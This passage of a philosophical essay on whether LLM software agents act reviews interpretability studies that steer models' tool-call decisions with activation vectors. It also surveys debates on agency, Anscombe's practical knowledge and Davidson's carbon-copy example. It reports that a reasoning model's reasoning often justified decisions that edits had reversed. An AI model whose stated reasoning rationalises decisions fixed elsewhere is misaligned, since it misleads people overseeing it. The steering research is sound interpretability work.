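The network's state before it writes anything offers some evidence. At each layer, the network represents each position in its input as a list of numbers, called an *activation*. Researchers can record these numbers, alter them, and see whether the output changes.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, used this method to study whether a model calls a tool at all. They wrote pairs of long prompts that differed in one verb. For example, a model would call a file-writing tool when asked to *write* a function, but answer in ordinary text when asked to *discuss* it. They kept only pairs where one prompt led to a tool call and the other didn't. They tested seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, ranging from 4 to 24 billion parameters. For each model, they used 300 pairs for analysis and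 another 200 for testing.

In their main model, Qwen3-8B, they took the activation at the last position of the prompt as it entered layer 24, and averaged the difference between the two prompts of each pair. With h for the activation, the resulting *tool-call vector* is

μ = average of [h(prompt with "write") − h(prompt with "discuss")],

where "write" and "discuss" stand for five verbs of each kind. Adding μ to the activation on the test prompts of the "discuss" kind raised the share on which the model would start a call from 0 to 100 per cent. Subtracting it on the "write" prompts lowered the share from 100 per cent to 0.

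These figures are clean partly because the researchers had selected prompts on which the verb was decisive. A harder test used τ²-Bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations with many tools and thousands of tokens of history. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7 per cent of the calls that Qwen3-8B would have made, and adding it produced calls in 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model would have written text. A random vector of the same length stopped 1.5 per cent of calls when subtracted and produced none when added. Across the seven models, subtraction stopped 36.7 to 97.0 per cent of calls, and addition produced calls in 7.5 to 92.0 per cent of turns. Gong and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results.

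On requests without an explicit verb of action, they subtracted one and a half times the vector and stopped every call in six of the models. But in another control, a random vector of that length stopped 73.8 per cent of the calls in one of the six, so some of the effect there may come from disturbing the network in any direction.

The vector seems to reflect something that suppresses tool calls more than something that starts them. With a neutral verb such as "handle", Qwen3-8B gave the opening of a call an average probability of about 0.85, and the "discuss" verbs reduced this to about 0.004. The researchers had decomposed the relevant layers into 655,360 features, and switching off five of them raised the share of "discuss" prompts that led to a call from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent. The outcome also depended on what the available tool would let the model do about the request. "Review" led to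 a call in 4 per cent of cases when the tool wrote files, and in every case when the tool submitted reviews.

All of this concerns the first token of the output. In these models a call opens with a special marker, which is the same whichever tool, file or number comes next. Gong and colleagues did not test the choice of tool or the arguments. Their results support the claim that the model settles whether to begin a call before it writes anything, but do not show whether it has by then settled the call as a unit.

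In Qwen3-8B, a clear preference for the marker becomes visible in the activations only at layer 27, after the intervention, which is evidence against the idea that the vector merely raises the marker's score. In five of the other six models, however, the preference was already visible before the intervention layer.

To study the choice between tools, Wu and colleagues averaged a model's activations over two or three requests for each tool, then added the difference between two tools' averages to the activation for a new request. In eight models, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of 210 pairings. Without the intervention, the models named that tool in at most 1 per cent of pairings, and adding random vectors instead switched the call in at most three.

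Most of these switches came from an edit at the last layer, which can change only the first token of the answer. The model then continued from that token. When the edit turned a translation request into a call to a music tool, the model supplied "hello" as the name of the song. But no edit at that layer could turn get_weather into get_news, because both names begin with the token "get" and the model completed the name from the original request. With 150 tools, the success rate in three of the models fell to between 20 and 25 per cent, and in at least nine in ten of the misses the model produced the intended tool's first word but completed it as the name of a different tool.

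The redirected model resembles Clare, who starts running with no distance in mind and then makes it a mile. It did not produce its first token for the sake of the call that the token became part of. Wu and colleagues also edited the middle layers of three models, which switched more calls than simply raising the score of the tool's name. Ordinarily, therefore, part of the choice of tool exists before the output layer. The arguments seem different, because giving a model the new tool's name directly, without any edit, changed them in similar ways, and attempts to control an argument's value failed.

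So the best reading of the two studies is that a model may decide whether to call a tool, and to some extent which one, before the first token, and may work out the arguments as it goes. The call can still be basic. Hornsby's walker had not planned her detour around the hole, but that does not turn her walk into a series of smaller basic actions. A call would have to be fully worked out before it began only if basic actions had to be simple.

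Gong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, and models that reason in text before they answer may make their decisions at a different point. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict a reasoning model's decision to call a tool from its activations before generation, in some cases before the first token of reasoning. Altering the activations reversed the behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the reversed decision instead of resisting it.

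But *Why2Speak* (2026) found the opposite order in a model that reasons about whether to intervene. Before the reasoning, a statistical test had a 0.664 probability of ranking a randomly chosen case of intervening above one of not intervening, where 0.5 is chance. That was hardly better than the 0.631 possible from the text alone. After the reasoning, the probability was 0.976. The tasks and models differ, so neither result refutes the other. Even where the reasoning does produce the decision, the model does not call the tool by reasoning, just as a person who thinks about whether to raise her arm does not raise it by thinking.

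### If language models are not agents

So far we have assumed that the software can act. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny this. They require an agent to meet three conditions. It must produce or sustain itself, and so distinguish itself from its surroundings (*individuality*). Its goals or norms must come from what it needs to continue existing (*normativity*). It must also be the source of its interactions with its environment (*interactional asymmetry*). A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane, sugar is good for it because of how it stays alive, and it regulates its own movement.

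They argue that a language model depends on people to maintain it, has goals only because developers trained it towards them, and responds to prompts. They concede that tools and memory bring it somewhat closer to being the source of its interactions, but think this is not enough without the other two conditions. They call what a machine carries out an *operation*, whose function outsiders define, while an agent defines its own *actions*. They reserve *task* for what either can do.

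Goddu, Noë and Thompson reach the same conclusion more bluntly in *LLMs don’t know anything*. They argue that language models are models, and therefore tools, like a map or an abacus. Just as a map helps people find their way without having a destination of its own, language models perform our tasks and none of their own. In their view, it would be better to say that the models "do not really do anything at all".

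The comparison with a map is stronger against claims about knowledge than against claims about action. Engineers can connect much of a flight simulator's software to the controls of an aeroplane, and it is then no longer just a model of flying. Putting a language model in a harness makes a similar change. Goddu and colleagues could reply that an autopilot is also a tool, and that having effects does not make something an agent. That is true, but the argument then depends on what else an agent needs, which Barandiaran and Almendros try to specify.

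Other philosophers require less of an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning, and doing all this with some independence. They see little reason to deny that even a sponge larva or a robotic vacuum cleaner has some agency, and they rank current AI agents well above these, while accepting that people still set most of the goals of such systems. Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, also treats agency as a matter of degree, but adds that an agent must weigh its goals consistently enough not to undo at one moment what it did at another.

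van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, stand between the two camps. They think there is a threshold, but that being alive or conscious is not part of it. What an agent does must depend on what it, as an individual, has learned and achieved, on its repertoire of responses and on its surroundings, and its actions must change these in turn. They judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents, but that a system combining such a model with a lasting memory and suitable tools might become one.

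Much depends on whether an agent's goals must grow out of its own continued existence. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a person's habits, as well as metabolism, can form an identity that sustains itself through what she does. They deny that a language model has anything similar, because its activity does not affect it. That is right for a model whose parameters no longer change. It is less clearly right during reinforcement learning, when the model's outputs lead to changes in its parameters, although developers still choose the reward. The disagreement is therefore partly about what current systems are like and partly about whether norms that came from someone else can ever become a system's own. People get many of their goals from parents and employers, but they can usually come to reject them.

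If the sceptics are right, some of the results above still hold as claims about operations. The call still causes the copies and consists of a finite number of tokens, and the experiments still show what is already fixed in the network before the first token. "Wrote a call" and "made ten copies" can still describe one event, since events that are nobody's action can also be described by their results, as when lightning starts a fire. But Davidson's notion of the primitive would no longer apply, because nothing would be intentional under any description. The know-how criterion would not apply either, and in its place there would only be facts about which texts the system can produce without further instructions.

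The copies might still result from someone's action. The user wanted them and brought them about by typing a request, so she would be the one who made them. Her basic action would be the typing, and the call would be one of the means by which the typing produced the copies, although she did not write the call and may never have seen it.

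## What is it to know what one is doing without observing it?

Hornsby's criterion for a basic action concerns what an agent must already know in order to act, whereas Elizabeth Anscombe asked what an agent knows about her action while she is performing it. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe held that a person who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. She made two separate claims about this knowledge: it does not rest on observation, and it is, in a phrase she took from Thomas Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands". Kirley recounts in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* that for many years most philosophers thought counterexamples, above all one of Davidson's, had refuted the thesis that intentional action requires such knowledge. But even if people sometimes act intentionally without it, they usually have it, and one can still ask what kind of knowledge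 it is.

### The negative claim

Anscombe introduced the negative claim early in her book to pick out intentional actions without using the word "intentional". If you ask a man why he is ringing a bell and he replies that he didn't know he was ringing it, he was not ringing it intentionally. The same is true if he knows only because he has just heard the sound and looked at his hand. But someone who writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut can say what she is writing, as can the woman making out a cheque in the dark.

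This kind of knowledge extends beyond action. People normally know whether their legs are crossed without looking, and Anscombe thought they do not work it out from any separate sensation either. Lam's *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge* (dated 2023 but published in May 2026) uses a wider notion of observation, on which a person observes whatever she can be said to *notice*, including that her legs are crossed or that her foot is tapping to the music. But nobody says she noticed what she was intentionally doing. Lam's definition therefore separates knowledge of one's actions from knowledge of one's posture, which Anscombe's negative claim alone does not.

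The claim is easiest to accept for bodily movements, but people also paint walls and open windows intentionally. Opening a window is moving in a way that makes it open. So if a woman knows that she is opening the window, she seems to know that it is opening, which anyone else in the room would learn by looking. Anscombe rejected the reply that the woman knows only what she is doing and has to look to find out what is happening, because it treats the doing and the happening as two different things. "I do what happens", she wrote. She also rejected the idea that someone who thinks she is moving her toe is "in a sense" moving it even when it stays still.

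Schwenkler (2011) describes how these thoughts conflict. If we start from the special way in which people know their own actions, we are tempted to treat action as something internal that they are bound to know about. But on Anscombe's formula, action takes place in the world that everyone can see, so it is hard to understand how anyone could know about it without observing it.

### The positive claim

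A geographer's knowledge of a mountain depends on the mountain, but Aquinas thought that the world is as it is because of what God knows. Anscombe thought that people's knowledge of their own intentional actions also comes before its object in some way, and she called it *practical knowledge*. She called knowledge derived from its object *speculative*, which here does not mean uncertain.

Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words. But if both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective should correct his list to "margarine", while the shopper cannot fix his mistake by changing his. Anscombe described the shopper's kind of error with a remark borrowed from Theophrastus: "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment".

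Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, explains that practical knowledge causes the thing known in the sense of what Aristotelians call a *formal* cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is. In his example, Vashti cracks an egg to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Without her understanding of what she is doing, the same movements could belong to someone making an omelette for lunch. Her knowledge makes her hand movement, the cracking of the egg and the cooking of breakfast into one action with means and an end, much as meaning makes some chalk marks into a sentence.

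Schwenkler thinks a formal cause is not enough. In an example he takes from Wittgenstein, leaves blowing in the wind think "now I'll go this way" and "now I'll go that way". Even if their thoughts always matched their movements, the leaves would not be acting, because the wind would carry them to the same places without the thoughts. Schwenkler therefore adds two conditions from Aquinas. The thing known must be within the agent's power, and the agent's knowledge must serve to bring it about. A shopper who wants butter and discovers he has picked up margarine will put it back, whereas someone who picked up the packet only to see what was in it will just change his mind about the contents.

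At least one of Anscombe's two claims can therefore hold without the other. A person can know that her legs are crossed without observing it, as the negative claim requires, even if her knowledge isn't the cause of anything. Whether practical knowledge can rest on observation is more controversial.

### The director who receives no reports

Anscombe brought the two claims together in section 45 of *Intention*. She imagined a man who directs a project, such as constructing a building, purely by giving orders. He cannot see the site and nobody sends him reports. To give the right order at each stage, he has to know how far the work has got. A normal director would find this out by looking or asking, but this man has to imagine it, and Anscombe admitted that his imagination would have to be superhuman. He must also settle everything in the right order, whereas someone idly considering how to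 build a house can leave many points open. Anscombe called his knowledge of what is done practical knowledge.

Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, takes this example as Anscombe's definition of practical knowledge and explains why she made it so strange. The director carries no bricks, so his agency cannot consist in moving his body. He perceives nothing of the site, so his knowledge cannot come from observing it. He is the builder because he decides what happens next at each step and so gives the work its structure of means and ends. Özaltun adds that if he mentioned the roof, then some windows, then the foundations, he might say nothing false, but he would not be building.

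Anscombe then asked what the director knows, and answered first that he can say what the house is like. One objection is that he can say only that the house is like this *if* the workers have obeyed his orders. Anscombe compared this to saying that things are as one imagines them if what one imagines is true. The example of the writer at the blackboard is meant to show what is wrong with the objection. If someone asked the writer what she was writing with her eyes shut, she would answer "I am a fool", without adding "if my intention is being carried out". Özaltun argues that her answer is not short for one that includes this condition.

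But the chalk might fail to leave a mark, just as workers might disobey. Anscombe then wrote the sentence that has caused most of the trouble: "my knowledge would have been the same even if this had happened". If her knowledge would have been the same with a blank board, it is hard to see how it could be knowledge of what is on the board. She remarked that someone might call this a funny sort of knowledge, and then repeated the remark from Theophrastus. She also saw why William James had made a mere idea the real object of the will, since the idea is there whatever the chalk does. She suggested that the nearest thing to an act of will that cannot fail is giving someone a possession he admires by saying "It's yours!", which works only because property is a matter of convention.

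The director is the closest precedent in this literature for a software agent that only issues calls. Both act by producing words, and neither sees the work that others carry out. Unlike the director, the software agent normally receives some text in return, though a reply such as "accepted" would tell the director very little about his house. The director also specifies more than the agent does. He decides where every door goes, and so can say where the doors are. A man who ordered "a house" and left the rest to a foreman could not say where the doors were, however obedient the foreman was. The agent in the running example specifies the file and the number of copies, but leaves the choice of servers to the tool. If it has practical knowledge of the copies at all, that knowledge could include their number but not where they are.

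### If the workers ignore an order

Suppose the director orders a door in the north wall, but the workers ignore him and build a solid wall, and nobody tells him. He goes on to give orders for the roof. He does not know that there is a door, because there isn't one. It is less clear what he does know, and whether he would have known more if the workers had obeyed.

On Özaltun's reading, if the workers had obeyed, the man who gave the order would have known without inference that there was a door, the same fact a visitor could learn by looking at the wall. When the workers ignore the order, this knowledge fails, and no smaller piece of practical knowledge takes its place. His failure about the door is unusual because it lies in the door not getting built, rather than in any misjudgment of evidence. Özaltun compares him to someone who says "I will visit a friend" and gets lost on the way. What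 she said was not true, but the sensible criticism is that she should have brought a map, not that she should have said something else. For Özaltun, acting is itself a way of knowing, and it can fail in its own way, through bad performance.

Other philosophers think the director has this special knowledge only of his intention or his attempt. Özaltun attributes to H. P. Grice and Sarah Paul the view that an agent knows her intention in this way, and to Brian O'Shaughnessy the view that she knows her trying. On these views, the director whose order was ignored still knows that he meant there to be a door, or that he tried to have one put in. He would have had the same special knowledge if the workers had obeyed, so anything he knew about the door itself would have had to come from another source.

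Richard Moran thinks the agent knows the description under which she is acting intentionally, such as "putting in a door". When the action succeeds, this description is also true of what happens. When the workers ignore the order, the director still knows the description, but nothing on the site fits it. Özaltun objects that it is unclear what such knowledge has to do with the agent's power to bring things about.

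Michael Thompson holds that people have practical knowledge only of what they are still doing, never of what they have done. On this view, the director could know that he is building a house with a north door while the work is going on, just as Hornsby's Ann was running a mile although she never finished it. Whether he is still putting in the door after the workers have ignored him presumably depends on whether someone may yet correct the omission. An ordinary director would find the solid wall and repeat his order, but this one will never find it. Thompson's view also fits the example poorly, since Anscombe's first answer was that the director can say what the house *is like*, which includes walls already standing.

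Özaltun's seems the best of these interpretations of Anscombe. It attributes the troublesome sentence to an imagined objector, like those in Wittgenstein's later writing, and treats the remark about a funny sort of knowledge as ridicule. Its weak point is that Anscombe wrote the sentence in the first person, about her own example, and gave no clear sign that someone else was speaking. Adrian Haddock thinks she was speaking for herself, but only about an unfinished action that has met with a hitch. Other passages support Özaltun, however. Anscombe says that if a man is pumping water towards a house through a pipe with a hole in it, his claim to be replenishing the water supply is not true. She also says that it makes sense to speak of knowledge only where someone could merely think he knew.

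Özaltun's view implies that the director can lose his knowledge without anything changing in his mind. That is not absurd, since someone looking at a stopped clock may feel just as sure as someone looking at a working one. A greater difficulty arises if the workers usually ignore half of what he says but happen to obey every order today. The house is then exactly as he says it is, because he said so, yet he hardly seems to *know* what it is like.

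Schwenkler uses the pump example to raise this problem. If the pipe usually leaks but happens to be sound today, the man may replenish the water supply intentionally without knowing that he is doing so. Özaltun could answer that someone with so little authority over the workers does not control the building work and so is not its agent. But the workers are following his orders today, and if he is not the builder, it is hard to say who is. Obedience therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for the director's knowledge.

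### Knowing by inference

If the director needs reliable workers, perhaps he relies on knowing that they are reliable. Paul took this approach in "How We Know What We're Doing" (2009), arguing that people infer what they are doing from what they intend. The writer at the blackboard knows that she intends to write "I am a fool" and that her hand and the chalk normally work, so she concludes that she is writing it. She does not have to observe the board, but this kind of knowledge still depends on evidence, since her confidence in the chalk rests on earlier observation.

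Any agent that knew its actions in this way would need to know its own intentions by some other means, have grounds for thinking that such intentions usually succeed, and combine the two, though perhaps not consciously. The account handles cases of luck well. A director can know that there is a door if the workers are reliable, but not if unreliable workers happen to have followed the order. If reliable workers ignore an order once without saying so, the director reasons well from true premises to a false conclusion.

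*Alienation or Regress* (2020) argues that this approach either makes agents' knowledge of their own actions alienated or leads to a vicious regress. One reason to worry about alienation is that a friend who knew the writer's intention and her skill with chalk could reach the same conclusion by the same steps, so her knowledge of her action would be no different in kind from his. A regress may follow if drawing an inference is itself something she does and knows she is doing, since she would then need a second inference to know about the first. One could avoid the regress by saying that the inference simply happens in her, but that brings back the worry about alienation.

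Paul also objects to the other side's view that an agent's intention is a kind of knowledge of what she will bring about. People often foresee side effects that they do not intend, and Paul argues that this view would count those side effects as intended. Schwenkler replies that knowledge of a side effect can play a different role from knowledge of what one intends. The man at the pump may notice that his arm is casting a curious shadow on a rockery, but he will not adjust his movements to preserve it. If he learned that the water was not reaching the house, he would do something about it.

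### Entitlement and its limits

Lucy O'Brien and Yannig Luthra propose that people need no evidence for their beliefs about what they are intentionally doing, because being rational agents entitles them to these beliefs. According to Lam, Luthra argues that people ought to act on the basis of practical reasoning, and can do so only by acting intentionally. A requirement can apply to someone only if she is in a position to know when she is meeting it. For example, nobody can be obliged to keep her heart at eighty beats a minute if she has no way of telling how fast it is beating. So people must be in a position to know what they are intentionally doing, and must therefore have some warrant for their beliefs about it.

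Lam objects that it is unclear whether this argument is a proof or an explanation, and that it fails as either. As a proof, it shows only that people's beliefs about their actions have some warrant, so someone who thinks the warrant comes from observation can accept every step. As an explanation, it gets the order backwards. If you ought to save a drowning child, it follows that you can, but the duty does not explain why you are able to swim. Similarly, the norms of practical reason apply only to someone who is in a position to know what they are doing, so those norms do not explain why they are in that position.

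He allows that defenders could reply that warrant is itself a normative matter, so perhaps norms can explain it even though they cannot explain the ability to swim. But he thinks this reply is ad hoc without independent support. If he is right, the same caution applies to software. A developer may reasonably require an agent to report its actions truthfully. The requirement makes sense only if the agent can find out what it has done, but it does not explain how the agent could find out.

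Lam's own account, in *Stipulative Agency* (2021), compares knowledge of action to knowledge by stipulation. In Saul Kripke's example, someone who defines a metre as the length of a certain stick knows that the stick is a metre long without measuring it. Similarly, the speaker of Anscombe's "It's yours!" knows whose it is now because she has just settled that. The comparison is more natural for what an action is meant to be than for whether there is a door in a distant wall, which no one can settle by stipulation.

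### Knowledge made of intention

Campbell, in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, questions the assumption, shared by most of these philosophers, that all knowledge involves belief. She argues that practical knowledge involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief. To allow for this, she adopts John Hyman's view that knowing a fact is being able to use it as a reason. An intention underlies this ability in practical knowledge, as a belief does in ordinary knowledge.

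Suppose Campbell thinks she is drinking her own coffee but has picked up yours. When you point this out, she will put your cup down and pick up her own, rather than just revise her opinion and go on drinking. An intention sets a standard for what she does, whereas a belief has to match the facts. This explains why the mistake is in the performance and why she needs no evidence. Evidence is for bringing a judgement into line with the facts, and here the facts have to come into line with the judgement. If she also knows that she is spilling some of the coffee, but does not intend to, she knows this in the ordinary way, by belief.

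An agent of Campbell's kind would need real intentions, which guide what it does and put it at fault when it does something else. It would also need to be able to use the fact that it is doing one thing as a reason for doing another. Only facts can be known, so the director whose order the workers ignored has no knowledge of a door. But his case fits Campbell's account less well than the coffee case does. Campbell can correct her own performance as soon as she learns of the mistake, while the director can correct the workers' performance only by giving another order.

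Lam argues against Campbell that people also have *beliefs* about what they are doing, and that these beliefs seem to have a warrant that does not come from observation. Adding a second kind of knowledge, made of intention, would not explain how people get that warrant. Campbell allows that an agent may have ordinary knowledge of her action alongside the practical kind. But Campbell would then need a separate account of where the ordinary knowledge comes from, and for the director it could not come from perception.

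### Practical knowledge that needs perception

Schwenkler accepts Anscombe's claim that an agent's knowledge of what he is doing is practical, but rejects her claim that it cannot rest on observation. Suppose the man at the pump wants to poison the people in the house and has learned that the pipe often breaks. He has a gauge that shows how much poison is in their water supply, and he knows that he is replenishing the supply because he sees the reading rise as he pumps. This knowledge rests on perception, but Schwenkler considers it practical because the man uses it to guide his action. If the reading stopped rising, he would look for the fault or try another pump.

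Anscombe would have divided the man's knowledge in two. She accepted that a director normally uses his senses or reports all the time, and does not give the next order until he knows that the workers have carried out the last one. But she classed what he learns from these as speculative, and separated it from the account he could give of his action without observation. Schwenkler replies that this division fails here, because the man has to know that water is reaching the house in order to know that he is replenishing its supply. This seems right for a man who has been warned about the pipe. But it does not show that he needs the gauge to know that he is *pumping*, so Anscombe's negative claim may still hold for that description.

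Schwenkler's account may make practical knowledge too easy to have. Suppose the detective has instructions to tap the shopper on the shoulder whenever the man picks up the wrong packet. The detective now uses what he sees to control what the man buys, yet he is not doing the shopping. Schwenkler could answer that the detective has practical knowledge of a different action, making sure the man buys butter. That is plausible, and it fits his use of O'Shaughnessy's distinction between perceiving one's own action and observing it. An agent who perceives what she is doing is changing it as she goes, rather than watching it take its own course as an observer would.

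On this account, an agent needs some power over the outcome, a way of perceiving it when success is in doubt, and a readiness to correct what goes wrong. The director with unreliable workers has no way of perceiving the outcome. Imagining the door does not give him one, because he would imagine it just as vividly if it were not there. A daily report from the site would, and what he learned from it would be practical knowledge if he was prepared to repeat an order that the workers had ignored.

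The text that a software agent reads after a call could play the same part if the text varies with the call's effect and the agent would act differently if the text were different. The reply "accepted" does not vary with the effect, so it could not play this part.

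## Can one act intentionally while knowing only that one is trying?

Anscombe's director receives no reports, but he never doubts that his orders have produced a house. Donald Davidson imagined a man who does have doubts. The man wants to make ten copies of a document, so he writes on the top sheet of a stack, pressing hard so that the carbon paper between the sheets transfers his writing to those below. As he writes, he cannot tell whether the marks are reaching the lowest sheets. If they are, Davidson thought, the man is making ten copies intentionally without knowing it. If Davidson is right, Anscombe was wrong to hold that people always know what they are intentionally doing.

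### Two versions of the example

Davidson gave the copying example twice. In "Agency" (1971), he wrote that the copying *may* be intentional although the man does not know he is doing it and "all he knows is that he is trying". In "Intending" (1978), he put the example in the first person and made it stronger. In this version, he does not even believe with any confidence that he is succeeding, but if he is producing ten legible copies, he is "certainly doing it intentionally". *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* (Hunter 2015) quotes both passages, along with a companion example from 1978 in which a man writes a will to provide for his children and doubts until his death that it will succeed.

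In the 1978 version, the man does not even have a confident belief about what he is doing. This rules out the view, which the first version left open, that acting intentionally requires such a belief but not knowledge.

Davidson gave no reason for the word "certainly". One could answer that the man does know he is making copies, since he started the project himself, or that he is not making all ten intentionally, since nobody wins a lottery intentionally. Stathopoulos, in *Knowing Achievements*, therefore thinks that the example persuades people only because they tacitly accept a more general argument:

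1. Some of the things people do intentionally, such as making ten copies, are things a person can know she is doing only if she knows that she will end up having done them.
2. Whatever a person can do intentionally, she can do intentionally without knowing that she will end up having done it.
3. So people can do some things intentionally without knowing that they are doing them.

The first premise concerns what Stathopoulos calls *achievements*. A woman is outliving her enemy only if she ends up outliving him, and she is winning a race only if she ends up winning it. But she can be building a helicopter and never finish it, so she can know that she is building it without knowing how the project will end. Building a helicopter and getting to the moon are both hard, but only getting to the moon is an achievement in this sense, so the distinction does not depend on difficulty.

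### What is it to try?

The man in the 1971 version knows that he is trying. Jennifer Hornsby argued in *Actions*, as Brian O'Shaughnessy had before her, that a healthy woman who lifts her cup is also trying to lift it. Suppose a friend wrongly believes that the cup is stuck to the table. He sees her reach for it and says "She's trying to lift it". He is right, even though the cup comes up easily. His mistake made no difference to what she did, so she would have been trying even if he had not been there. One can imagine a doubtful onlooker for any intentional action, so people try to do everything they do intentionally. It sounds odd to say so only because people usually speak of trying where there is some doubt or difficulty, and the remark therefore suggests a doubt that nobody has.

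Hornsby held that every action *is* a trying, rather than something that follows one, and that the trying causes the body to move if all goes well. William James reported a case in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that seems to show a trying without the movement. A patient who had lost all feeling in one arm closed his eyes and was told to raise that hand to his head while someone held the arm still. When he opened his eyes, he was astonished to find that his hand had not moved. He had evidently tried to raise it, since otherwise the result would not have surprised him.

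The patient also believed that he had moved his arm, and he cannot have believed this because he felt it move. The belief seems to have come with the trying. Perhaps healthy people's beliefs about their movements come in the same way, but a healthy person would notice at once if someone were holding her arm. So James's case does not show that she can do without feeling altogether. She may rely on feeling to notice when something has gone wrong, even if she doesn't rely on it to know that she is moving when all is well.

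Davidson had a more modest view of trying, on which an attempt always consists of something the person can do without trying, such as moving a hand. This fits the man with the carbon paper, whose attempt to make ten copies consists of writing heavily on the top sheet. If so, "all he knows is that he is trying" understates what he knows, because he also knows that he is writing and pressing hard. James's patient fits Hornsby's view better, because he made an attempt but his hand didn't move, so the attempt could not have consisted of moving it.

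What someone is trying to do can also go far beyond moving her body. As McGinn remarks, people try to fix things and to find love. To know that he is trying to make ten *copies*, the man has to know what his pressing is for, but he can know this without knowing anything about the state of the tenth sheet.

### "He is making ten copies"

One reply to Davidson, which Kirley traces to Kevin Falvey, relies on the grammar of the word "making". Falvey pointed out that people can truly say they are doing something even when success is in doubt. A woman may be driving to a friend's house even if an accident will prevent her from arriving. She may also be driving there while heading down the wrong road, provided she will turn round when she notices. If practical knowledge, Anscombe's name for an agent's knowledge of her intentional action, is knowledge of what is under way, it does not require a guarantee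 of success.

Michael Thompson and Will Small apply this to an ordinary user of carbon paper. He writes on the full stack, then checks how far down the marks went. If he has only six good copies, he removes them and writes again on what is left. Throughout, he is making ten copies and knows it, even though the first pass did not reach the bottom. When he finds blank sheets, he learns that he has not finished, not that he has failed. Kirley calls this man the *Mundane Copier*. For him, the first premise of the argument is false, because he can know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will end up with ten.

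Thompson and Small go further and claim that if the man ends up with ten copies, only his knowledge can explain why this is no accident. Otherwise, they think, his writing and the finished copies are connected in a way that does not depend on his intelligence.

In *Success and Knowledge in action*, Kneer objects that the grammatical point covers only some verbs. A man who turns back halfway was still crossing the street, but a swimmer who gives up after a few strokes was not crossing the Channel, and someone who leaves half of his soup was not finishing it. Kneer admits that the distinction between such verbs is unclear. The Channel example suggests that it does not depend on the verb alone, since most people would agree that a swimmer who turned back within sight of France had been crossing.

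The reply has a more serious limit, which Thompson and Small accept. Suppose the man has only one chance to write on the stack and must then hand over whatever he has. Kirley calls him the *Desperate Copier*. Because he cannot correct a shortfall, he is making ten copies only if the marks are going through to the bottom now. He does not know whether they are, so the first premise seems true in his case.

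Stathopoulos suggests that even here one could deny that the man is making ten copies intentionally. A runner intentionally takes part in a race and may end up winning it. Likewise, the man intentionally presses on the paper and, if things go well, ends up with ten copies. Stathopoulos thinks this way of talking is at least as natural as Davidson's. It is less natural when the man looks back on what he did. He wanted ten copies, chose a sensible way of making them and succeeded. It would be strange to tell him that, because he had only one chance, he did not make them intentionally.

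### Luck, doubt and skill

Thompson and Small have a different reason for saying that the Desperate Copier does not make ten copies intentionally, namely that his success is too lucky. Thompson compares the copier's writing to buying a lottery ticket, and Small compares him to someone with no speed or training who sets out to run a four-minute mile. The copier and the lottery player both know that they will succeed only if what they are doing now is enough, and neither knows whether it is.

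Kirley rejects this comparison because a fluke is not the same as a success that surprises the person who achieves it. In one of his examples, a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up. He has a five in six chance of winning, so a win would hardly surprise him, but it would not be intentional. In another, a dancer has performed a difficult move in practice but panics at the recital, convinced that she will get it wrong. If she gets it right, she does so intentionally, even if she is surprised.

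The dancer differs from the player in knowing how to do the thing. According to Kirley, the copier knows how too, since he could make ten copies again in similar conditions. This knowledge also explains why his success is no accident, which Thompson and Small explained by his knowledge of *what he is doing*. Kirley suspects them of assuming that anyone who knows how to do something must know that she knows how, an assumption to which the dancer is a counterexample.

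Davidson did not explain why the copier is in doubt, and much depends on the reason. If he has a strong hand and good paper and is merely a worrier, he is like the dancer. If nobody has got more than six copies from this kind of paper, and today's stack happens to be unusually thin, he is closer to the lottery player. But the worrier still seems to be a counterexample, and only one is needed.

Kneer tries to show that the worrier does have knowledge. He relies on an *externalist* view of justification, on which a belief can be justified by facts that the believer cannot vouch for, such as the reliability of his method. He adds that the truth of a claim about the future may depend on when someone assesses it, an idea he takes from the philosopher John MacFarlane. We could then look back at ten finished copies and say that the man was making them and that he knew he was.

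This might help a man who half believes he is succeeding. It seems less likely to help one who has no belief on the matter, since a reliable method cannot justify a belief he does not have. If asked afterwards, the copier would probably say he had not known it would work.

### The batter

Shepherd and Carter (2023), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, think Davidson left his example open to the objection that the man succeeded by luck, because he said so little about the man's control over what he was doing. They replace the man with the baseball player Albert Pujols, who is trying to get a hit, which means hitting a thrown ball so that he can safely reach first base. In 2003, Pujols got a hit in 35.9 per cent of his official turns at bat, compared with a league average of 26.3 per cent. Suppose that as he swings, he believes he is getting a hit, and he is.

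Shepherd and Carter argue that Pujols gets the hit intentionally, because it results from control he built up over years of practice. But they deny that he knows he is getting it, because they take knowledge to require *safety*. Roughly, a belief is safe if it would also have been true in most similar situations in which the person formed it in the same way. Pujols fails in about two of every three attempts, so his belief could easily have been false. They conclude that failing this often in similar circumstances rules out knowledge but not intentional action.

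The batter, unlike Davidson's copier, is confident, so a lack of confidence cannot explain his lack of knowledge. Someone might still deny that batters ever get hits intentionally, but it is harder to deny that players score intentionally from penalty kicks in football, another of Shepherd and Carter's examples. Players score from about 75 per cent of these, and it would be odd to say that a striker who picks her corner and hits it has not scored intentionally. Yet a belief that is wrong one time in four is a poor candidate for knowledge. The player in Kirley's dice game wins more often than the striker scores, but he does not win intentionally. So whether a result is intentional depends not only on the odds but also on how much the person's own skill contributes to it.

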